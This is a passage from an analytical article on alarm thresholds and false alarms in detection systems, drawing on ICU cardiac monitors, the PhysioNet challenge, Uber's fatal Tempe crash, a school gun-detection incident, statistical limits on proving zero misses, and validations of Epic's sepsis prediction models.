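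Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening.

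Many of these false alarms were avoidable. The monitors recorded seven leads, which are different electrical views of the heart, but the software did not make full use of them. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one lead. The patient with 45% of the reviewed alarms had weak signals in six leads and an adequate one in the seventh. Using all seven would probably help the detector rank real emergencies above false ones, so a hospital could have fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

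Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a monitor could prompt the nurse to change the limit in such cases.

### Do people really stop responding?

The San Francisco study is strong evidence that intensive-care staff hear a great many false alarms. Drew and colleagues write that when only one alarm in ten is true, it is not surprising that staff ignore alarms. That inference is reasonable, but they did not test it, because they counted alarms and not staff responses. They also reviewed only events that had raised an alarm, so the study gives no miss rate for the monitors.

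Before a patient's heart stopped at a well-known US hospital, the monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The federal agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The case shows that this can happen, but we can't tell from one case how often it does.

Later work relies heavily on reviews and questionnaires. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review from 2020, reports that 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant and that reacting to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. It adds only that the overload "may" lead nurses to respond late or not at all. The lost time matters even if no one is fatigued, because a nurse who is silencing a false alarm at one bed isn't free to answer a real one at another. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska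 and colleagues (2023), in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, gave a questionnaire to 400 Polish nurses. A questionnaire can show that nurses feel worn down by alarms, but it can't establish the share of real alarms they answer, which is the number used in the formula.

Survey results in computer security differ on whether false alarms are a serious problem. Morin and Moore, in *Towards Cost-Balanced Intrusion Detection in OT Environments*, cite one survey in which security analysts named false alarms as an obstacle to their work, and another in which most of the managers interviewed did not consider them a major issue and worried more about budgets and a lack of automation. Perhaps the managers see less of the problem because they don't work through the alerts themselves. The industry figures that Morin and Moore collect suggest that analysts miss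 alarms simply because there are too many to read. Large firms receive at least 25,000 alerts a day and their analysts can process about 1,700, so 93% would go unread however diligent the analysts were.

It is harder to establish whether fewer alarms lead to a better response. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding an alarm would have removed 70% of alarms. The analysis used stored data and did not measure the effect on patients. Drew and colleagues were still completing a randomised trial of a longer delay for low-oxygen alarms when they wrote.

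Research on better algorithms often has the same limitation. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a 2022 review, groups 28 publications that try to relieve alarm fatigue by removing false heart-rhythm alarms. Twenty come from one competition, which used stored recordings. A recording can show that an alarm was false, but not whether a nurse would have come sooner without it. A hospital that wants to use the formula therefore has to measure $r$ on its own wards, by logging which real alarms staff answer and how quickly.

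### Filtering out false alarms

That competition was the 2015 challenge run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, and described by Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*. Entrants had to write a program that decides whether to pass or suppress an alarm that a bedside monitor has already raised. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms, from four hospitals and three monitor manufacturers, and kept 500 of them hidden for testing. Each recording covered the five minutes before the alarm, with two ECG leads and at least one pulse or blood-pressure signal. At least two experts had judged each alarm true or false.

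The score was

$$\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN},$$

where $TP$ counts true alarms that the program passed, $TN$ false alarms it suppressed, $FP$ false alarms it passed and $FN$ true alarms it suppressed. For a nearly perfect program, suppressing a true alarm costs about five times as many points as passing a false one. At a score of 0.81 it costs a little over four times as many.

If missing a real alarm is five times as bad as sounding a false one, a detector should sound any alarm with at least a one-in-six chance of being real. Five times seems low for heart rhythms that can kill within minutes, if the only harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary walk to the bedside. It is easier to defend if false alarms also make staff slower to answer real ones.

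The best program that used only data from before the alarm scored 81.39 out of 100, and the best that could also use the next 30 seconds scored 85.04. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the first suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones, while the second suppressed 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alarms with the mix of true and false alarms that Drew and colleagues found. The results are only a rough guide, because Clifford and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent real false-alarm rates.

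| | No filter | Immediate filter | Filter with a 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed | 112 | 103 | 111 |
| False alarms passed | 888 | 107 | 178 |
| Precision | 11% | 49% | 38% |

The immediate filter hides nine real emergencies. To make up for them, staff would have to answer the remaining alarms about 9% more often, for instance 54.3% of the time instead of 50%. With the 30-second wait, an increase from 50% to 50.5% would be enough. These increases are small given that precision rises from 11% to 38% or more, so the filters look worthwhile. However, this assumes that staff would respond more often, which was not measured, unlike the loss of true alarms.

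Delaying an alarm can also be dangerous. All 12 of the long ventricular tachycardia episodes in San Francisco were life-threatening, and Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay before that alarm "too extreme".

Researchers have since improved on the winning entries. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (2019) reports a higher score on the hidden test than any earlier published method, and found that adjusting how heavily training penalized each type of error helped. Progress is uneven across heart rhythms. *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (2020) used the 750 public recordings to test a neural network that reads a single ECG lead. The network made no errors on alarms for extremely fast heart rates, but for ventricular tachycardia it suppressed 9% of the true alarms and let through 12% of the false ones.

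### A one-second delay in Arizona

Uber's experimental self-driving system also used a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

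| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that she is in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

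Uber called the delay "action suppression". If avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it was concerned about false alarms, in which the system would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently.

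When the delay began, even the hardest braking available to the system could not have prevented the collision, so the timeline doesn't support blaming the woman's death on the fear of false alarms. Because a separate rule stopped the system from braking hard merely to soften an impact, removing the delay would only have brought the warning and the gentle slowdown forward by one second. This might have helped, but the system had already lost more than four seconds because it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

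The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak operator supervision, Arizona's lax oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

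Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a ban on using the brakes to soften an impact, which left the operator as almost the only safeguard. After the crash, Uber phased out the delay, lifted the ban and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

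The crash also suggests that people don't always respond better when there are fewer alarms. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing the failures of an automated system that rarely fails. Although too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a system, they can also stop watching it after long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

### When the response does the harm

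In Baltimore County, Maryland, a false alarm caused harm because people responded to it. On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert, which searches security-camera footage for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating Doritos while he waited for a lift home. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen says police came out with their guns pointed at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

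The human check worked within two minutes, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who could act on the alert. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds, and enlarging the picture on a phone could hide the cancellation message. The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the software, but Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part.

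*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports from the same investigation that Omnilert's own staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they sent on to the schools over two years required a call to the police. This suggests that fewer than about four in 10,000 flagged objects led to a police call. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects worth a closer look rather than plain mistakes. A lawsuit by Allen and three other students alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If so, its probabilities seem unlikely to be calibrated.

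The case shows a weakness in treating the cost of a false alarm as one fixed number. In an invented example, a false alert normally takes up $5 of staff time, but one in 1,000 ends in an armed response that does $100,000 of harm. The average cost is about $105, and armed responses account for 95% of it. Halving the number of false alerts would halve the total cost, but a cancellation that reliably stopped the police response would remove nearly all of it with no change to the detector.

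The students, rather than the company or the school district, bore most of the harm. Their lawsuit could make the defendants pay for some of it. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the schools and the county among the defendants. A company that had to pay for false alarms would have a reason to consider them when setting its threshold.

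Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Matthews reports that an injured student sued in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert's system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company did not properly disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility. No court has established either allegation.

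If the handgun was never clearly in view, a lower threshold would have produced more alerts like the one at Kenwood and still missed it. If it was in view and scored just below the threshold, a lower one might have given some warning. Two incidents aren't enough to tell whether the threshold is too high or too low. The inspector general's figures aren't enough either, because they cover only the alerts the system raised. Estimating the system's sensitivity would require knowing how many guns passed in front of the cameras without triggering an alert.

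## Can a detector be tuned to miss nothing?

Any detector with a low enough threshold misses nothing, because it raises an alarm on every case. People who ask for zero misses usually want a threshold that catches every anomaly but also raises no alarm on most normal cases. The obvious way to find one is to score every recorded anomaly and set the threshold at the lowest score. Suppose the water plant has records of 19 failed pumps, and the least unusual of them scored 3.1. A threshold of 3.1 would have caught all 19.

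The next failing pump may score 2.9, however. To work out how likely this is, assume that the 19 known failures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that the 20 could have happened in any order with equal probability. Ignoring ties, each of the 20 is then equally likely to have the lowest score. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the lowest belongs to the new pump, in which case the detector misses it. With $n$ known anomalies, the chance of missing the next one is

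$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The argument depends only on how the scores rank, so it applies to a large neural network as well as to a weighted sum. A better model scores the weakest known anomaly further above the normal cases, which cuts false alarms, but with 19 known anomalies the chance of a miss is still 5%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 known anomalies and 0.1% takes 999, but no number of them can bring it to zero.

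In practice the chance of a miss is often higher. If the model learned from the same 19 failures, training raised their scores, and the threshold rose with them. A new failing pump's score doesn't get that increase, so it is more likely to fall below the threshold. The formula also doesn't apply to a new kind of failure, because that failure is not exchangeable with the old ones.

A zero-miss threshold also depends on one case, so a single bad record can ruin it. If a technician once logged a healthy pump as failed, and that pump scored 0 (the average for a healthy pump), the threshold drops to 0 and about half of all healthy pumps set off the alarm.

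### Training a network for zero misses

*Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (Bougaham and Frénay, 2025) is the most direct attempt to get around this. It continues a project with a car circuit-board manufacturer that wanted no defect to get through. Earlier methods trained a network in the usual way and picked the zero-miss threshold afterwards. Bougaham and Frénay wanted to train the network with that threshold in mind.

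They based their loss, the quantity that training reduces, on AUROC. Since AUROC is the share of anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly scores higher, the loss goes through such pairs and adds a penalty whenever the anomaly does not win by a margin $\gamma$. If $s_p$ is the anomaly's score and $s_n$ the normal case's, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma-(s_p-s_n)\bigr)^2.$$

The printed formula has the two scores the wrong way round and would train a network to rank normal cases higher, but the intention is clear from the text. After a warm-up period, the loss ignores normal cases except the highest-scoring ones, which cause the false alarms when a threshold is low enough to catch every anomaly. This improves only part of the area under the curve, hence the name "partial AUC". After training, the threshold is set at the lowest score of any training anomaly.

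They tested a small network on six datasets: photographs of leather, hazelnuts and grids; the partner's circuit boards; measurements of breast tumours; and card payments. A separate model first turned each photograph into a table of differences between the item and a reconstructed normal version. They split each dataset into five parts, trained the network on four and measured its errors on the fifth. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

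Sensitivity averaged 92.52% and the false-alarm rate 20.43%. A threshold that missed nothing in training therefore missed about one in 13 new anomalies. The table compares each miss rate with the formula's prediction, where $n$ is the number of anomalies used for training, four fifths of the total.

| Dataset | Anomalies | False-alarm rate | Predicted miss rate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
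| Breast tumours | 212 | 29.92% | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| Card fraud | 492 | 37.89% | 0.3% | 2.72% |
| Circuit boards | 174 | 21.72% | 0.7% | 4.39% |
| Leather | 92 | 20.58% | 1.3% | 5.61% |
| Grids | 57 | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10.58% |
| Hazelnuts | 70 | 12.19% | 1.8% | 20.86% |

Only the tumour data come close to the prediction. On the other five datasets, the network missed four to 12 times as many anomalies as predicted. Overfitting is the likely reason, because the same anomalies were used to train the network and to set the threshold. This seems clearest for the grids, where the false-alarm rate of 0.28% suggests that the network had separated its training examples almost perfectly, which left the threshold too high for flaws it had not seen. Setting the threshold on held-back anomalies would fix this, but anomalies are scarce. Holding back 19 of the 57 flawed grids would leave only 38 for training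 and still allow a 5% chance of missing the next flawed grid.

Two earlier partial-AUC methods had average sensitivities of 88.19% and 87.14%, with false-alarm rates of 8.27% and 6.86%. Compared with the more sensitive of these, the new method's sensitivity was 4.3 percentage points higher, but its false-alarm rate was also 12.2 points higher. A version that used every normal case throughout had 91.50% sensitivity and a 24.53% false-alarm rate, so concentrating on the difficult normal cases seems to have improved both rates slightly. The comparison is probably biased towards the new method, because Bougaham and Frénay chose each method's settings by its results on the same held-out parts that they report, and they tried 225 combinations for their own method against 10 for the version that used every normal case.

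The fraud result looks much worse at a realistic base rate. The original data contain 492 frauds and, by the paper's count, 284,807 normal payments. Bougaham and Frénay kept a random 492 of the normal payments to save memory and time. In that balanced sample, 72% of the alarms would be real. With all the normal payments included, the false-alarm rate of 37.89% would produce about 108,000 false alarms alongside 479 detected frauds, so only about 0.4% of the alarms would be real. The better of the two earlier methods would catch five or six fewer frauds and raise about 40,600 fewer false alarms. The new method is therefore preferable only if one missed fraud is at least as bad as some 7,000 false alarms.

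Bougaham and Frénay accept that their detector misses some anomalies, and they propose that a person check the doubtful cases. Their review band runs from the threshold down to the lowest-scoring anomaly that the detector missed in the validation data. It contains 14.71% of all cases on average, and they call these checks necessary "to guarantee no false negatives". But the guarantee covers only the misses they used to set the band. The band's lower edge is a second zero-miss threshold, and the next anomaly can score below it too. If the band comes from one validation part with 11 flawed grids, the chance of this is up to 1 in 12 by the counting argument. Reviewers would catch some anomalies that the alarm misses, but these checks are in addition to the alarms.

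### How many anomalies does proof take?

Suppose a detector's threshold is already fixed, and it catches all of $n$ new, independent anomalies in a test. Its true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero, since a detector with that miss rate passes the test with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

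because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty catches in a row show only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and the exact formula that Tong and colleagues use gives 2,995. A single miss among 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

The $3/n$ and $1/(n+1)$ results describe the same uncertainty. If someone sets the threshold at the lowest score among $n$ held-back anomalies, the true miss rate depends on which anomalies were held back. It averages $1/(n+1)$ and exceeds $3/n$ about one time in twenty. With 999 anomalies, the miss rate averages 0.1%, but anyone who wants to be 95% sure that their own detector's miss rate is below 0.1% needs about three times as many.

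Three thousand anomalies are hard to find. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about three million cases to get that many, and someone has to identify them without relying on the detector, because the detector raises no alarm for the ones it misses. The anomalies also have to be independent, since three thousand sensor readings from a dozen pump failures provide little more evidence than a dozen anomalies would.

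Engineers who build safety systems have faced this problem for decades. The software in the main protection system of England's Sizewell B nuclear power station had to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure before engineers could rely on it. That was enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for functions such as opening a relief valve when a reactor overheats. Each of its four safety integrity levels has a permitted range for the probability that the function fails when needed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how many demands in a row a function must handle to show that its failure probability is below a given limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*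 (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the larger numbers in the standard's Annex D, which match the strict end of each range. All counts below are for 95% confidence.

| Level | Permitted probability of failure | Demands to show it is below the upper limit | Demands listed in Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
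| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If a detector's miss counts as a failure on demand, the average miss rate of 7.48% in Bougaham and Frénay's experiments falls in the range for level 1, the least demanding level. This comparison is generous because the limit applies to the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve, so the detector's misses can account for only part of it. If the detector is allowed half of the 0.1% limit for a level 3 function, proving that it stays within that half takes about 6,000 anomalies.

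No level requires a failure probability of zero. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, explain that a safety case allows some misses as long as the risk stays tolerable. For a detector of hacking attacks on a car's internal network, they derive an acceptable failure probability of 0.01. Demonstrating it would take about 300 attacks without a miss. They also point out that the standards of the time had no requirements for machine learning. The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revision of Annex D among the changes. A separate ISO/IEC specification on functional safety and AI was still in draft in April 2026.

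As Ladkin and Littlewood explain, the arithmetic is valid only if testers notice every failure and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor reject this kind of statistics for most software, because a program does not fail at random the way a worn bearing does. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February and started on 1 March 2016 would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. They add that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

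This objection applies less to a detector's misses than to ordinary bugs. Which anomalies turn up is largely a matter of chance, so a test on a random sample of them is informative. But the point about restarting the count applies fully. A bank that retrains its fraud detector every month has a new detector each time, and last month's 3,000 catches are not proof of how the new one will perform.

### Which error does a guarantee limit?

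Conformal methods generalize the counting of ranks. They use a set of held-back cases to choose a threshold for any scoring model. If those cases are exchangeable with future ones, the threshold limits one type of error, and the choice of held-back cases determines which type.

Most users have plenty of normal cases but few anomalies to hold back, so they set the threshold on normal cases, as the water plant did for its pumps. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the resulting guarantee that a normal case will raise an alarm with at most the chosen probability, largely regardless of the model. The guarantee doesn't limit misses. A detector that scores cases at random satisfies it, but misses 99% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

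A detector that limits false alarms can miss anomalies even when it scores them perfectly. *Beyond Validity* (2026) tests batches of 1,000 cases against 1,000 held-back normal ones, with a method that keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below 10%. The strongest evidence that a case is anomalous is a score higher than all 1,000 normal ones, which a normal case gets by chance about one time in 1,001. In a batch of 1,000, the method flags cases with such scores only if there are at least ten of them. With ten anomalies in the batch, it caught all of them. With five, its expected sensitivity was 3.1%, although every anomaly had a perfect score. With 2,000 held-back normal cases, it would have caught all five.

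Anomalies hidden among the supposedly normal cases raise the threshold here too. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that the false-alarm rate is then often lower than the user asked for, and the detector misses more anomalies.

Limiting misses requires a held-out set of labelled anomalies. With $n$ of them and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is their $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. With 999 anomalies and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 50. The detector then misses the 49 held-out anomalies with the lowest scores, and the chance of missing the next anomaly is 5%.

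Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used a method of this kind for driver warnings and for a robot that grasps objects, typically with about 50 examples of danger. They also proved that if a method uses only the ranking of the scores and assumes nothing about their distribution, guaranteeing a miss rate of $\epsilon$ from $n$ anomalies requires a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(n+1)\epsilon$. With 100 anomalies and a target miss rate of 0.1%, the detector must flag about 90% of normal cases, however good the model is.

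The guarantee from Luo and colleagues holds on average over the possible sets of held-back anomalies, so it needs fewer of them than the high-confidence guarantee of Tong and colleagues. For a 5% miss rate, it needs 19 instead of 59. Luo and colleagues overstate how many anomalies the high-confidence version needs. They use a general inequality that would require about 600, because it doesn't account for how little the number of misses varies when misses are rare.

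Luo and colleagues argue that the average miss rate is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because misses can be correlated, so many cars could fail to warn their drivers at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two sets of real driving data.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) measures how false alarms change as the miss limit gets stricter. Sandireddy tested two public detectors that look for fire and smoke in camera images, with three ways of turning their output into one score per image. He set thresholds on half of the 4,306 test images, measured errors on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The average miss rate met the target in every case. With the usual fixed threshold of 0.5,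 one detector missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%.

When the detector was allowed to miss at most 5% of anomalies, the false-alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%. Lowering the limit to 1% raised the rate to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some images, such as one with a tiny fire on the horizon, scored 0.00 because the detector found nothing in them. Only a threshold of zero would catch these images, and it would also flag every other image.

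A detector can also meet its error limit on average but exceed it for one group of cases. In Sandireddy's experiment, the detectors stayed within the 5% limit overall but missed more than 8% of images that showed only smoke, often the first sign of a fire. Images with both fire and smoke were easy to detect and brought the average down. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found a larger gap in videos of surgery, where a system has to confirm that the surgeon has a safe view before the surgeon proceeds. It wrongly confirmed about 10% of unsafe views overall, the intended rate, but 17% to 21% of those that experts disagreed about. A stricter rule limited the error for disputed videos as well, but with one of the models it cut the share of safe views that the system confirmed in time from 33% to 11%.

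Labelled anomalies can also reduce the number of false alarms that come with a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained a network to outline tumours in medical images while accounting for the limit on misses that would be applied later. This cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average compared with adding the limit only after training. Bougaham and Frénay had a similar idea about training, but their method has no guarantee because they lacked a separate set of anomalies for setting the threshold.

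### Higher stakes need more evidence

In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) ties the amount of evidence needed to the harm a miss does. The paper is theoretical and considers a specialised system that does routine work by itself, with a detector that hands over any task where a mistake would be fatal. If the loss from one miss grows tenfold, the miss rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same, as in the cost formula for thresholds.

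Suppose a company will accept an average loss of $1,000 per anomaly. If a miss costs $1 million, the miss rate must be at most 0.1%, and by the $3/n$ rule it takes about 3,000 anomalies to show this. If a miss costs $10 million, it takes 30,000. Qian shows that the number needed also grows roughly linearly with the loss from a miss when the developer has to choose the detector from the data, provided that some available detector makes no misses on the known kinds of fatal task. Without such a detector, his general bound grows with the square of the loss.

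Building a very sensitive detector may be far easier than proving that it is sensitive. Qian points out that a test's miss rate can fall exponentially as it collects more independent evidence about a case. Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate then takes the same number of extra measurements per case, but proving the reduction takes ten times as many labelled anomalies.

Those labelled anomalies also become scarcer as safety improves, because a well-run system hands over dangerous tasks before they turn into disasters. Qian suggests taking examples from history, simulation or other people's failures, but using any of these makes it less safe to assume that the known anomalies resemble the next one. For example, a simulated pump failure is useful to the plant only if real pumps fail the same way.

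Qian proposes handling new kinds of anomaly by handing over every task that doesn't belong to a category someone has declared and tested. This protects against unknown categories but causes more false alarms. It fails if someone has declared a category safe when it contains fatal cases, and he accepts that more data from the same categories would not reveal the mistake. For that risk he recommends capping the loss, for instance with a spending limit. A cap that reduces the cost of a miss from $10 million to $1 million also reduces the number of anomalies required as proof from 30,000 to 3,000.

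## How well do sepsis detectors work in hospitals?

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection starts to damage its own organs. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of cases at nearly 50 million a year worldwide, and about 15% of hospital patients with sepsis die in hospital. Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many milder illnesses, and no single test is enough to diagnose it.

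Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, and with fluids and other drugs if the patient's blood pressure has fallen. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. For patients whose blood pressure has already dropped, Papareddy and colleagues give a figure of 7.6% an hour. Patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early, so delay may account for only part of these figures.

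The harm from a false alarm depends on how staff respond. Checking on the patient takes a nurse a few minutes, but if a doctor orders blood tests and starts antibiotics, someone with no infection may be exposed to side effects. Needless antibiotics also help resistant bacteria spread, and resistant infections kill an estimated 1.27 million people a year. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists heavier antibiotic use and more resistant infections among the possible harms of screening. Frequent false alarms can also make staff slower to respond to real ones.

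### The first Epic model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model is less likely to fit quirks in its training data. Every hospital got the same weights. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

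In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. They found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of septic patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

This result differs from Epic's own partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied only on billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to the hour sepsis began.

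Version 1 also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns nothing new from a score that rises after the order. When Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before treatment in 2024, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can tune this version on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

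The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 emergency and hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 visits, or 3.3%. A patient counted as septic if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics and, at around the same time, a standard score of organ function had worsened by at least two points. This is a computable form of Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research.

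Wong and colleagues compared the four systems by setting the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
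| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic visits excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its precision at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. At the sites with the lowest precision, version 1 raised about 13 false alarms for each true alarm, and version 2 raised about seven.

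MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC and the lowest false-alarm rate. But its precision was lower than Oregon Health & Science University's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Copying another hospital's alert threshold is risky. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended starting at 25. That threshold would miss more than 40% of the study's septic patients at Michigan and fewer than 40% at Emory. The scores are also not calibrated probabilities, so a hospital cannot work out a threshold from the consequences of missed cases and false alarms alone.

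### The patients left out of the count

Because Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60%, the model missed 40% of the septic patients in the study, or about 2,960 people. Fixing sensitivity makes it easier to compare sites and versions, but a hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases. When Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 with a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of septic patients, flagged 19% of those without sepsis and had a precision of 11%.

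The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, which removed almost a third of all septic visits at Michigan. If those patients count as misses, the model flagged 42% of septic patients before onset at Michigan and 54% at Emory, with the other two systems in between. This count is harsh because no detector can give much warning of sepsis that is already present within an hour of arrival. Doctors may also recognise many of these patients without help. But a hospital that buys the software to catch sepsis on arrival should know that the 60% excludes them.

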